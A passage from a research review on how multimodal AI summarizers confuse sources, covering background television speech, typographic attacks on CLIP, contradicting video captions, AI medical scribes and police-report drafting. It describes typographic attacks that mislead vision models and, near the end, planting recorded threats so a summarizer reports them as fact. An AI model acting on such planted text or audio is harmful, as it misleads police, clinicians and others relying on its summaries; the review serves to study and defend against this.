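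Xiong and colleagues conclude that the models detect the acoustic evidence but don't act on it, though their measure of detection doesn't really establish this. The measure compares a clip whose words match its sound with one whose words conflict with it, and counts a change whenever the model's answers to the two are graded differently. A model that answered only from the words would be right on the first clip and wrong on the second, so it would look highly sensitive to sound. GPT-4o-Audio scored 94.0% for sensitivity to emotional tone but named the correct emotion in only 0.4% of the conflicting clips.

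A newer and stronger model shows the same tendency. Lee, Park and colleagues (*HEAR Who Said What*, 2026) asked 20 models questions about real meetings, conversations and broadcasts, such as which other remark came from the same speaker as a given one. They then replaced one remark with the same words in another speaker's cloned voice, which changed the correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96.2% of these identity questions correctly on the original clips, but got both versions right in only 47.6% of pairs. It apparently often guessed the speaker from who would plausibly have said the words. With a television on, that kind of guess could attribute a film character's line to the resident.

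Training can weaken this tendency. Lee and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-Omni on about 60,000 questions, many with swapped voices, and rewarded it for writing an accurate transcript with speaker labels before answering. Its score on the same pairs rose from 8.6% to 70.8%. However, these labels, like those from ordinary diarisation, don't mark playback.

*MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests assistants in conversations with several people, reports that replacing the audio with a transcript with correct speaker labels gave the most help to models that were worst at understanding audio. For these models, a cascaded system with accurate labels may work better than direct listening, although such labels are hard to get from a noisy room.

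### Strangers talking in the background

Voice assistants that listen while they talk face a simpler version of the problem, because they have to decide whether to react to a voice at all. In *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5*, Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025) played 100 synthetic remarks on unrelated topics, in a stranger's voice, while an assistant was speaking. They made the remarks 15 decibels quieter, muffled them and added an echo to imitate distant speech. The assistant was supposed to keep talking through these remarks but respond in a separate condition where the user interrupted.

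| Assistant | Responded to background speech | Responded to the user's interruption |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 93% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 70% | 33% |
| Freeze-Omni | 63% | 72% |
| Moshi | 21% | 50% |
| Nova Sonic | 1% | 24% |

GPT-4o Realtime responded to almost anyone, and Gemini responded to the stranger more than twice as often as to its own user. Nova Sonic's excellent score of 1% may only reflect a tendency to keep talking, since it also ignored most real interruptions. Moshi's 21% isn't a good sign either, because the model mostly fell silent or said something irrelevant.

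These systems are old by now. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) presents a newer model that responded to background speech less often than the other models compared on the same test. Television is still a difficult case. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026), which describes software for detecting speech meant for a device, reports that the most common false trigger is television dialogue with the intonation of a question.

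*A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) recommends filtering out sound from televisions and third parties, either by recognizing the user's voice or by having a language model judge whether the speech is relevant. Recognizing the user or the addressee suits an assistant but would fail on a body-camera recording, where the witness is talking to the officer and not to the software. A filter that kept only the officer's voice, or only speech meant for the device, would discard the witness's statement along with the film.

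## How signs, captions and screens override the visible scene

The audio models in the last section often relied on a speaker's words when the sound pointed to a different answer. Similarly, a label, sign or caption can change how a vision-language model describes a scene, even when everything else in the picture contradicts the text.

### The handwritten label

In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a list of possible descriptions and picks the closest. Within months, Goh and colleagues found that sticking a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP name the word on the label instead of the object. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on the same problem in household robots, cites their description of the model as "reading first, looking later".

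Words added to an image have the same effect. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows a cat that CLIP classifies as a goose because the word "Goose" appears across the picture. Researchers call this a typographic attack because the word is meant to mislead the model, but an innocent sign could also mislead it.

The weakness starts with how CLIP is trained. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. For each batch of captioned images, training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption relative to the similarity between mismatched pairs. This rewards reading text as well as recognizing objects. If a photograph of a shop is captioned "Miller's bakery", an encoder that can read the sign over the door will match the two more easily than one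 that only recognizes bread. Liu and colleagues attribute CLIP's ability to do both to this kind of training.

### Where the words enter

CLIP's image encoder cuts a picture into patches and processes them in layers. In each layer, units called attention heads move information between the patches and a summary token, which ends up representing the whole image. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where written words enter that summary. They added wrong labels to photographs and trained two simple classifiers on the summary token at each layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the added word.

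Information about the object built up gradually through the layers, while information about the added word was scarce until it rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifier identified the word more than 99% of the time in every model tested. The rise came just after a few attention heads that concentrate on the part of the image containing text. When the researchers made these heads ignore the image patches, the word lost much of its influence. For one picture of a firearm with the word "banana" on it, the probability of the answer "firearm" rose from 3.2% to 75.4%.

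Liu and colleagues used a different method on five CLIP models and also found that some heads deal mainly with text and others mainly with objects. When they replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the method picked out nearly the same text heads, so these heads seem to respond to how writing looks, whether or not it means anything. The team found similar units in the image encoders of three newer vision-language models, Qwen, InternVL and Gemma. These responded most strongly to pictures with signs, menus, product labels or watermarks, and one in InternVL also responded to typewriter keys. These examples don't show how much the units affect the models' answers.

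A full vision-language model then passes the encoder's output to a language model, together with the user's question. Many such models pass on the patches as well as the summary token, and Hufe and colleagues warn that written words can still reach the language model through the patches after the text heads are turned off. The language model has learned mostly from text, where written statements are the only evidence. It therefore probably treats a legible caption much like a sentence in its instructions, while it has to infer what the rest of the picture means.

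### Captions that contradict the video

VisualTextTrap, a test from April 2026, measures how much on-screen text overrides the visible scene in video. In *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) built the test's 6,057 samples from three public video collections, LLaVA-Video, VideoMME and TemporalBench. Each sample has a four-option multiple-choice question about timing, actions, objects or positions. The video has no added text, a caption that agrees with the scene, or a caption that contradicts it. The team made all three versions for 389 groups of samples.

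Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the contradicting captions, usually based on one of the wrong answer options, and people checked them. In one video, somebody ties a horse to a green pole and then opens a black case. The false caption describes the person cleaning the stable, which is one of the options. The caption stays on every frame, in varying colors and positions, without covering the part of the picture that answers the question.

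The researchers graded each contradiction on a five-level scale:

1. The caption concerns a side detail and doesn't directly rule out the correct answer.
2. It attaches an action or state to the wrong person or object.
3. It gives the right object a wrong property, such as a different color or posture.
4. It is incompatible with the scene, for example putting something on the floor that is on the table.
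5. It is the exact opposite of the correct answer, such as left for right.

The main measure is the Hallucination Resistance Rate, the share of questions a model answers correctly when the caption contradicts the video. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, and a model that always chose the caption's answer would score zero.

| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
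| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 60.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2% | 42.6% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 49.7% | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 27.6% | 34.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8% | 28.4% | 12.1% |
| VTHM-MoE, the researchers' remedy | 77.1% | 42.6% | 52.7% |

A low resistance rate can mean that the caption misled the model or that the question was too hard regardless. The drop in accuracy after false text is added distinguishes these cases better. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 59.5 percentage points on LLaVA-Video and 49.8 on TemporalBench, so captions clearly caused most of its errors there. Gemini lost only 1.1 points on LLaVA-Video and 0.7 on VideoMME, but 15.2 on TemporalBench. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step about the video raised its resistance rate on LLaVA-Video only from 27.8% to 29.5%.

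As contradictions on LLaVA-Video went from weak to strong, the share of errors that matched the caption rose by about 16% for Qwen3-VL-8B but fell by about 32% for Gemini. A blatant contradiction may have made the false caption easier for Gemini, the stronger model, to detect. On the same videos, every model did worst on questions about timing, such as how often someone opened a refrigerator or which event came first, and police reports depend heavily on that kind of detail.

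Some of the paper's numbers can't be right. Qwen3-VL-235B is reported to have given the correct answer to 50.2% of the contradicted LLaVA-Video questions and the caption's wrong answer to 60.1%. The definitions of the two measures imply that both shares cover the same questions, so they shouldn't total more than 100%. InternVL3.5-241B has the same problem. The appendix also gives Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on VideoMME under false captions as 7.1%, not 28.4%, and Gemini's loss on those videos as 15.3 points, not 0.7. In both sets of results, false captions reduce the models' accuracy and affect Gemini less than the open models, but the exact scores are uncertain.

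### Encoding the text and the scene separately

The researchers' remedy, VTHM-MoE, starts from Qwen3-VL-8B and processes the same frames with two encoders, one for the scene and one specialized in reading text. For each patch it selects, it gives the language model the scene features, the text features and the difference between them. Halfway through the language model, it calculates a similarity score *c* between scene and text, from −1 to 1. The weight (1 − *c*)/2 then determines how strongly a conflict detector influences the choice among four small networks, called experts, which specialize in conflicts about timing, actions, objects and positions. This weight is close to zero when text and scene agree and grows as they diverge.

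The explicit difference signal seems to improve accuracy. Removing it while keeping both encoders lowered overall accuracy from 77.7% to 70.3% on LLaVA-Video and from 53.1% to 44.2% on TemporalBench.

With the remedy, a small open model resisted false captions far better than before, but it beat Gemini only on LLaVA-Video, which also supplied its more than 7,000 training samples. Gemini led by 17.5 points on VideoMME and 9.2 points on TemporalBench.

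In another odd result, the remedy on LLaVA-Video was 4.6 points more accurate with contradicting captions than with no text. The researchers suggest that stronger conflicts lead the system to choose the right expert more reliably. The system may also have learned to rule out one of the four answer options when it recognizes a caption as false. That shortcut would not help with a summary, where there are no options.

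### From captions to signs

VisualTextTrap uses overlay captions that are legible, stay on screen throughout and bear directly on the question. Most writing that a body camera films is different, since a sign may be in view for two seconds, at an angle, and be unrelated to the question.

Unlike an answer chosen from four options, a free-form summary can make clear that certain words appeared on a sign, but it can also add a false detail that no test question covered. If an officer walks past a "Beware of the dog" notice, for example, the summary could wrongly say that a dog was there. VisualTextTrap's scores can't predict how often that would happen.

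Photographed writing is closer to what cameras record than digitally added writing is. *SCAM* (2025) contains photographs of scenes with handwritten words, taken by nine people with different phones, handwriting and surroundings. It pairs each photograph with a clean one of the same scene and a version with the word added digitally, so researchers can compare real and artificial writing. *Not What You Asked For* reports that the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by an average of 26% in tests on this collection.

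Liu and colleagues used an image-editing model to add neon signs, street signs, billboards, engraved plates and other writing to photographs of objects. Five CLIP models averaged 57.7% accuracy on these pictures, compared with 81.5% on unedited photographs from a similar collection. The added text always named an object other than the one pictured, so an ordinary street sign would probably reduce accuracy less.

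These results make it unlikely that the problem is limited to captions. But the tests used single images and deliberately misleading words, and they measured whether a model identified an object correctly. None of them measured how often an ordinary sign puts a false sentence into a summary.

### Mistaking a picture for the thing

A television, poster or mirror can mislead a model even when it contains no text. The camera flattens both the room and the screen, so a face on a large television can look much like a face at a window. The edge of the screen, reflections on the glass and the way the view shifts as the camera moves help to tell them apart. A system that samples only a few frames from a long video may lose some of these clues.

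Few studies measure this kind of mistake. *MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a broader test of misleading images, includes two relevant categories. One covers confusion between an object and a flat picture of it, such as a photograph or painting, and the other covers mirror reflections. Each category has about a hundred pairs of nearly identical images, one ordinary and one misleading, with the same multiple-choice question for both.

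| | Flat pictures: ordinary image | Flat pictures: misleading image | Mirrors: ordinary image | Mirrors: misleading image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.3% | 74.8% | 86.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 84.1% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 64.5% | 86.5% | 54.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% | 29.8% |
| Humans | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 98.1% |

People had almost no trouble with either category, but every model in the table lost accuracy, especially with mirrors. The scores probably exaggerate the problem in everyday footage, because the researchers removed some pairs that two small models found easy. All four models are also well behind current models.

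Longer reasoning had mixed effects. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 49.5% to 72.9% on misleading flat pictures and from 36.5% to 63.5% on mirrors. The reasoning version of GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-5 Chat on flat pictures but worse on mirrors, where it scored 57.7% and GPT-5 Chat scored 70.2%.

Chen and colleagues also give a driving example, in which a car's perception system mistook figures on a billboard for objects on the road and braked sharply. The mistake can therefore have physical consequences, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it happens.

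### Virtual objects

Augmented reality (AR) adds virtual objects to a view of the real world, for example through a headset or phone. A body camera wouldn't film an object that exists only on somebody's display, but a recording of the display would include it, and a summary could then report the object as part of the room.

In *Advancing the Understanding and Evaluation of AR-Generated Scenes*, Duan, Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) tested three models from 2024 on 298 AR images and 20 ordinary ones. They used a general prompt, asking what was happening in the image, and a more direct one, asking whether it included virtual content and, if so, which objects were virtual and why.

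Gemini 1.5 Pro recognized virtual content in 61.4% of the AR images with the general prompt and 93.3% with the direct one. With the general prompt, GPT-4o recognized it in 71.4% of the images where it was obvious, such as those with glowing or crudely drawn objects, but in only 11.4% of those where realistic objects fitted naturally into the scene. A request for a summary is much closer to the general prompt, so a summarizer might easily describe a realistic virtual object as real.

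Even asking directly did not always work. GPT-4o mistook a virtual "Exit" sign above a sliding door for a real one, although it remarked that the sign looked out of place in a home. It correctly identified the sign as virtual when the picture showed a square marker of the kind AR apps use. A summary based on the first answer could describe a patio door as an emergency exit.

A model looking for virtual objects can also mistake real ones for virtual. Gemini correctly described a pair of real sneakers when they were shown alone, but called them virtual when a virtual pair stood beside them. None of the models reported virtual content in the 20 ordinary images, though that is a small sample. Five human volunteers each mistook between one and eight of those images for AR. On the hardest AR images, however, the volunteers were 27.1 percentage points better than the best model at correctly identifying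 and describing the virtual content.

A similar direct question might help with televisions and posters. A summarizer could first list the people who appear only on a screen or in a picture, then describe the others. Duan and colleagues didn't test this, and the sneakers example suggests that such a list would sometimes include people who were really there.

### The cost of ignoring text

The simplest protection against misleading text in an image is to stop the model from reading it. Hufe and colleagues did this by switching off the text heads they had found, which made up 4.5% to 10.1% of the heads in each model. The smallest CLIP model's accuracy on photographs with false written labels rose from 46.9% to 66.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed.

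The model became much worse at reading. When it had to match a picture of a word to the right entry in a short list, its accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Across five model sizes and two list lengths, accuracy fell by about 8 to 30 percentage points. The researchers advise against using these models where reading matters.

They also tried finding text with separate software and blurring it before CLIP processed the image. For all five models, this worked better than switching off the heads, and the smallest reached 68.5% accuracy on the falsely labelled photographs. But blurring does more damage to a record of an incident, because it removes number plates, house numbers, medicine labels and warning signs along with the misleading words. These are often the details a summary most needs to get exactly right. For example, only the number plate distinguishes a silver hatchback from others of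 the same model.

How much this matters depends on the task. Hufe and colleagues tested a medical model that classifies photographs of skin lesions, a task where writing in the image is seldom useful. On one dataset, false labels cut its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the text heads brought it back to 81.4%. X-rays, however, often carry a letter "R" to mark the patient's right side, and a model that ignored it could put an injury on the wrong side of the body.

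Liu and colleagues tried to limit the loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs by suppressing a text head only when its activity is higher than usual for a picture without text. One version of their method reduced the average loss from 1.0 to 0.2 percentage points while keeping most of the protection. But a number plate is also text, so it could trigger the suppression just as a misleading label would. The accuracy test on ordinary photographs measures whether the model recognizes the object, so it wouldn't show whether the model could still read the plate.

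VTHM-MoE avoids this loss by keeping the text and comparing it with the scene, and it still benefited from captions that agreed with the video. However, in all its contradicting training samples, the picture is right and the text is wrong, which isn't always true outside the test. If a camera films white powder in a sugar jar with a handwritten label that reads "rat poison", the label is the better guide to what the jar contains. A model trained to favour the picture could call the powder sugar. A summary could avoid choosing between them by describing "a sugar jar labelled 'rat poison'", provided that the system had kept track of which part came from the label.

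## How a summary loses the source of a statement

A system may record that the words "rat poison" came from a handwritten label and still describe the jar as containing rat poison in its summary. A language model can easily drop phrases such as "the label read" or "according to the neighbour" when it writes the summary, because they take up space without adding an event to the story. The summary can therefore be false even when the transcript is accurate.

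### Source, kind and certainty

A summary can lose three facts about a statement: who or what it came from, what kind of statement it was, and how certain the speaker was. It can keep one and lose another. "The neighbour said he had a knife" names the right source but is wrong if the neighbour only asked whether he had one. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in summaries of conversations, lists swapped speakers and changed meaning as separate errors.

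When a summary drops the source of an allegation, it presents the allegation as fact. If a resident says that her brother broke the window, a report that reads "her brother broke the window" presents her accusation as something the police established. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models retold real events as summaries and as stories. The researchers counted several kinds of distortion, including "laundering attribution", in which a claim apparently loses its link to whoever made it. This was common in both formats but more common in summaries, even though summaries scored higher on a simple measure of attributing language (0.65, against 0.28 for stories). The researchers excluded distortions that suited the narrator they had assigned, which may have lowered the rate for stories.

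A summary can also report one source and drop another that contradicts it. In an example from *Attributable by Construction* (2026), a drug company said an impurity had come from an outside supplier of solvent, while investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traced the contamination to the company's own plant in Ohio. A language model summarizing the coverage mentioned only the supplier, so its readers would not know that the FDA disagreed.

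The kind of statement matters because much of what people say does not report an event. They ask questions, make plans, quote others and correct themselves, and a film in the background adds fiction. The paper *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) describes meeting assistants that present a tentative discussion as a decision, or infer from general talk that somebody has accepted a task with a due date. Its eight error types include attributing a remark to the wrong participant, but none specifically covers a voice from outside the meeting.

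A summary can easily lose a speaker's doubt because people often express it in short, informal phrases such as "I think" or "maybe". A witness interviewed on a doorstep, for example, is likely to use such phrases. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese YouTube videos and found that summarizing reduced conversational expressions of doubt more than it increased formal ones.

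Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how AI summaries of medical documents change the certainty of findings. They used software to extract 9,184 pairs of a medical finding and the phrase that qualifies it, such as "possible" before "pneumonia", from 1,200 documents. Reviewers judged 82% of a sample of these pairs correct. Three models then summarized the documents for other clinicians. With a basic instruction, the models kept 50% to 55% of the findings. They dropped the qualifying phrase and stated the finding as definite in 38% to 42% of those, and made only about 2% more doubtful. About a third of the pairs were plain negations such as "no evidence of", so these figures cover more than hedged statements.

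Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found the same tendency in five models that rewrote single sentences. Most of the models raised expressed certainty at least one and a half times as often as they lowered it. On sentences from radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five successive ones. But when the models worked on the full findings sections of such reports, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences. This result probably differs from that of Du and colleagues partly because the teams counted different things, and many sentences in a report express no doubt that could be lost. Belem and colleagues also used another language model to judge certainty, and they had checked its judgments against human ones only for single sentences.

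### A constructed example

In the invented transcript below, an officer wearing a body camera talks to a resident and her neighbour after a disturbance. The officer has a radio on their shoulder, and a television drama is playing in the room.

| Time | Words | Modality | Source role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:14:05 | Did he have anything in his hand? | Live speech | Participant (officer) |
| 21:14:08 | I couldn't tell. He was shouting and pushing the door. | Live speech | Participant (resident) |
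| 21:14:13 | He said he'd come back tonight and finish it. | Television | Playback |
| 21:14:17 | I think it was her brother, but I didn't see his face. | Live speech | Participant (neighbour) |
| 21:14:22 | Second caller mentions a possible knife, not confirmed. | Police radio | Participant (dispatcher) |
| 21:14:28 | He grabbed my arm. No, sorry, my bag. | Live speech | Participant (resident) |
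| 21:14:34 | I'll photograph the door before I go. | Live speech | Participant (officer) |

A model that received only the column of words could write this:

> The resident's brother shouted and pushed the door while holding a knife. He grabbed her arm and her bag, and said he would come back that night and finish it. The officer photographed the door.

With all four columns, it could write this:

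> The resident said a man had shouted, pushed the door and grabbed her bag. She first said he had grabbed her arm, then corrected herself. She could not tell whether he was holding anything. The neighbour thought the man was the resident's brother but had not seen his face. The dispatcher relayed a second caller's unconfirmed report of a possible knife. The officer planned to photograph the door. A television was on during the conversation.

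The threat is the most serious error in the first version because it could lead the police to look for the brother that night or affect what a prosecutor charges him with. It is also the hardest to catch. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two speech-recognition competitions, points out that a summarizing model can compensate for some errors in the words and speaker labels it receives. For example, a model might use the context to discard a line about an officer turning into a frog. But the context makes the threat more believable, since a threat to come back fits well with a man who has just been shouting and pushing a door.

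The labels are essential for the television line but matter less for some of the other errors. The wording itself includes "Not confirmed", "No, sorry" and "I'll", so a model that uses these phrases could report the knife, the arm and the photograph correctly without labels. Even with all four columns, a model could still get them wrong if it ignored the phrases. A fuller table would also state that the remark about the arm was retracted and the photograph was only planned.

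### What three medical scribes wrote

The best evidence of such errors in finished products comes from AI medical scribes, which draft the doctor's note from a consultation. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. None of the consultations involved real patients; 57 were British consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated American ones, and 40 were scenarios the researchers wrote. The researchers found at least one verified failure in 177 notes, or 31.3%.

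Two of the scribes wrote up telephone calls as though the doctor had examined the patient. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still contained a physical examination section describing the rash. The patient had reported the rash, but the note presented it as something the doctor had seen. The audit found this kind of error in ten consultations. In a similar case, a note listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the clinic's measurements and recorded it as an impossible 13.7°C.

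Other notes recorded questions, plans and choices as things that had been done. One clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that advice as given in the current consultation. Another note recorded a heart tracing as performed that day, although somebody still had to arrange it with reception. When a clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, the note listed both as prescribed.

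The retracted treatment is the closest match to the resident's arm and bag. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately said "not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One scribe's note read "Thumb spica applied", and a second scribe made the same kind of error. The published schemes for classifying scribe errors had no category for this, because the clinician had mentioned the splint. All 11 findings of this type come from that one consultation, so the audit shows that the error happens but not how often.

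### How the audit counted errors

Fox and colleagues looked for errors by running Claude Opus 5 over every note twelve times. Eleven of these passes each looked for one type of failure, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The passes produced 13,678 possible errors, which the researchers cut to 5,898 by using the same model to judge importance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each read the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. This left 618 findings, many of them duplicates, which by one grouping represent about 265 distinct errors.

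Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had accepted. One, an author of the paper, upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings, and the other, who was independent, upheld 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 rejected findings in their samples to be real errors. So either the models rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with any finding a reviewer shows them. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their samples which explanation is correct.

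The count depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. On a fifth of the notes, the researchers replaced the reviewer's instruction to reject with one closer to how someone informally reads a note before signing it. The share of suspected errors that passed review rose from 10.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Neither standard is the correct one, but 31.3% is clearly near the strict end of the range.

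The strict standard excludes an especially large share of the suspected errors discussed here. The models accepted 32.2% of suspected errors in doses and measurements, which a reviewer can check against a number in the transcript. They accepted only 4.5% of the cases where a note seemed to present a plan or possibility as done or definite, because those cases are usually arguable. The audit also excludes any error that all twelve passes missed, and nobody reviewed the 7,780 suspected errors that the importance filter removed.

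Some features of the test could have raised the figure instead. The scribes had no patient records, and their notes sometimes contained invented names, sexes and dates where a hospital's system might have supplied the real ones. Without those errors, the rate falls to 24.8%. The audit had no doctor-written notes for comparison, so it can't establish whether the scribes do worse than people. The researchers build commercial evaluation tools, though they tested none of their own products and released their method.

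### What doctors report

In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments from doctors who used Abridge's AI scribe with real patients in a large American hospital system. The data covered 50,123 consultations and 470 doctors between June 2024 and October 2025. Only 55 doctors left written comments, 467 in all, of which 390 concerned safety. The researchers sorted these by topic and placed 37 (9.5%) in a group they called misattribution and misidentification. This group includes statements attributed to the wrong person and confusion about who was at the appointment, but also some incorrect past diagnoses.

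The 9.5% is a share of comments, not an error rate. Most doctors sent no comments, and one sent 151. A doctor who notices that the note has confused a patient with her husband may correct it without sending a comment. In a separate survey of several scribes, doctors also mentioned that the scribes had trouble recognizing speakers when more than one person came with the patient.

Neither study examines background speech separately. The audit verified 28 findings of statements attributed to the wrong person or source, but it doesn't distinguish mix-ups between people in the consultation from those involving a television or a voice in the corridor. One of the three scribes received only transcripts, so it couldn't have used sound to tell these sources apart. Dai and colleagues had the doctors' comments but no recordings to check them against. Both studies do show that scribes confuse sources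 even among people taking part in the conversation.

Relatives who speak for a patient are a common reason that a summary loses the source of a statement. In *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026) describe clinics where family members often speak for the patient, staff interrupt, and a consultation may last about two minutes. They warn that if diarisation (labelling who is speaking) attributes a patient's symptom to the clinician, the note can present a complaint as a medical finding. They found no large public collection of real Indian consultations that could be used to test how often this happens.

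### Stories from an empty house

Home camera software can also make errors when it combines many short clips into an account of the day, which Google calls Home Brief. Android Authority's *Google Home's latest feature might be in need of an exorcism* (2025) reports complaints from early users. One user's brief described somebody entering the living room, sitting in a recliner and coming back in the evening. The user said nobody had been home at any point in those 24 hours.

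Unlike the other claims, the return in the evening has to be inferred from more than one clip. A single clip can show a person in a room, but "coming back" means that two clips show the same person and that this person left in between. If either clip contains a shadow or a reflection instead of a person, the story makes the mistake more convincing. Another user said that indoor cameras had reported the lights of a passing car as a person moving in the room. An overview might also describe that person arriving and leaving.

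The complaints don't show where each error began. The software may have misread a clip, or it may have described the clips well and then joined them wrongly. To find out, a tester would have to compare each clip with its description, and the descriptions with the overview. Other users found their briefs accurate, and one called the first brief "spot on" and noted that the related clips appeared underneath it. Users can check the brief against those clips. Google began letting people ask for a Home Brief by voice in June 2026 (Google, 2026), and someone who only hears the answer may be less likely to open the clips.

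### Drafting police reports from noisy transcripts

*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascaded system from Axon that uses automatic speech recognition (ASR) to turn body-camera audio into draft reports. The paper lists other people's speech and radio chatter as hazards, along with the vehicle noise and overlapping voices that caused trouble in the Rochester footage. The main software measure against these hazards is a detailed prompt with instructions about quality and safety. The paper describes no step that labels a line as playback or background speech before the language model receives it.

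The remaining safeguards depend on the officer. Before drafting begins, the officer enters the type of incident and the severity of the charge, which the system withholds from the model so they can't influence the narrative. Where the transcript lacks information, the model leaves an INSERT statement, a marked gap for something the officer did or saw. The officer must edit every INSERT statement before continuing, then sign the draft with their full name.

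INSERT statements are a sensible way to stop a model from inventing missing details, but they would do little about the television in the constructed example. They appear where information is missing, and the actor's line supplies information, so the model may not leave a gap there. If the officer never asked whether the man had made threats, the line could even fill a gap that the system would otherwise have flagged. The officer would have to notice the false sentence among the finished ones without a prompt to look at it.

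Axon's evaluation doesn't test for this. Twenty-four experts compared 113 pairs of reports written with and without the system, without knowing which was which. Reports written with it scored higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75). Scores for completeness, neutrality and objectivity did not differ significantly. No category measured accuracy against the recording, and a report could contain a false threat and still score well on coherence if the threat fit the story.

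### Extracting statements before writing

Better instructions are the easiest remedy, and they help somewhat. When Du and colleagues told the models to rely only on the source and preserve uncertain statements, the share of retained findings that Gemini 2.5 Flash stated as definite fell from 38% to 24%. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, including one to preserve certainty, to a request to rewrite scientific findings as news. The share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so the instructions removed much of the bias but left many individual errors.

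A more thorough approach separates finding statements from writing about them. The system in *Attributable by Construction* first extracts claims from the source documents and ties each one to the exact words that support it. It groups claims that say the same thing, then writes from the groups. In the drug recall example, three articles reported that the recall was in the FDA's most serious class, and the system merged these statements into one claim with three sources. It kept the company's explanation of the impurity separate from the investigators' and marked the two as contradictory, so both were available when it wrote the summary.

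The system could label each statement it extracts from a recording with its time, modality, source role, kind and certainty. The resident's remark at 21:14:28 would become two entries, one about her arm, marked as retracted, and one about her bag. The system would then choose the entries relevant to the question and word each one to match its labels. It could write an entry marked as a plan as "the officer planned to", but not as "the officer did". It could not present an entry marked as playback as an action by anyone in the room.

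Indirect evidence suggests that asking for the labels separately would help. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify how certain a short passage was, it chose the correct level out of five 78.4% of the time. When it wrote summaries with the basic instruction, it preserved the certainty level of only 45.6% of the findings it kept. The two tests used different samples, but the model seems to classify certainty more reliably than it preserves it in summaries. An extraction step would have it label the certainty of each claim before it has to write brief, smooth prose.

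Extraction can't restore a source role that earlier steps have lost. If the model has to infer where the threat came from and gets it wrong, the false statement would carry a precise, official-looking label.

"Unknown" must also remain a permitted label. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, when a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. In another consultation, about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. If the scribe had written "answer inaudible", the doctor would have known to ask again.

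The same label would help if software could not determine whether the voice at 21:14:13 came from the television or from a man in the next room. The summary could state that an unidentified voice, possibly from the television, spoke of someone coming back that night to "finish it", and include the time so that the officer could listen to the recording. A system that has only the labels "officer" and "civilian", like the one tested on footage from Rochester, cannot record that uncertainty.

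Labeling too many statements "unknown voice" would make a report tedious, and officers might start to skip the labels. One compromise is to keep the label on every statement in the stored record but include it in the summary only when the statement could affect a decision. For example, the summary would include the label for a possible threat but usually not for a remark about the weather.

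## Instructions and false notices planted in the scene

In the constructed example, the threat came from a television drama that happened to be on. Someone could have deliberately caused the same false sentence to appear in the summary by playing a recording of a threat when the officer arrived.

Accidental background content rarely fits the facts of a case, which is why the claim that an officer had become a frog was easy to recognize as an error. Someone who plants content can choose words that do fit, test them on similar software beforehand and change them if they fail. An error that occurs in one in a thousand ordinary recordings could therefore be common in recordings where someone is trying to cause it.

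### Content that distracts, misinforms or commands

Distracting content makes the real evidence harder to use. A resident could turn up the radio while a neighbour describes a fight, leaving gaps in the transcript. Meaningless audio can also interfere, since even silence changed some answers from audio-language models.

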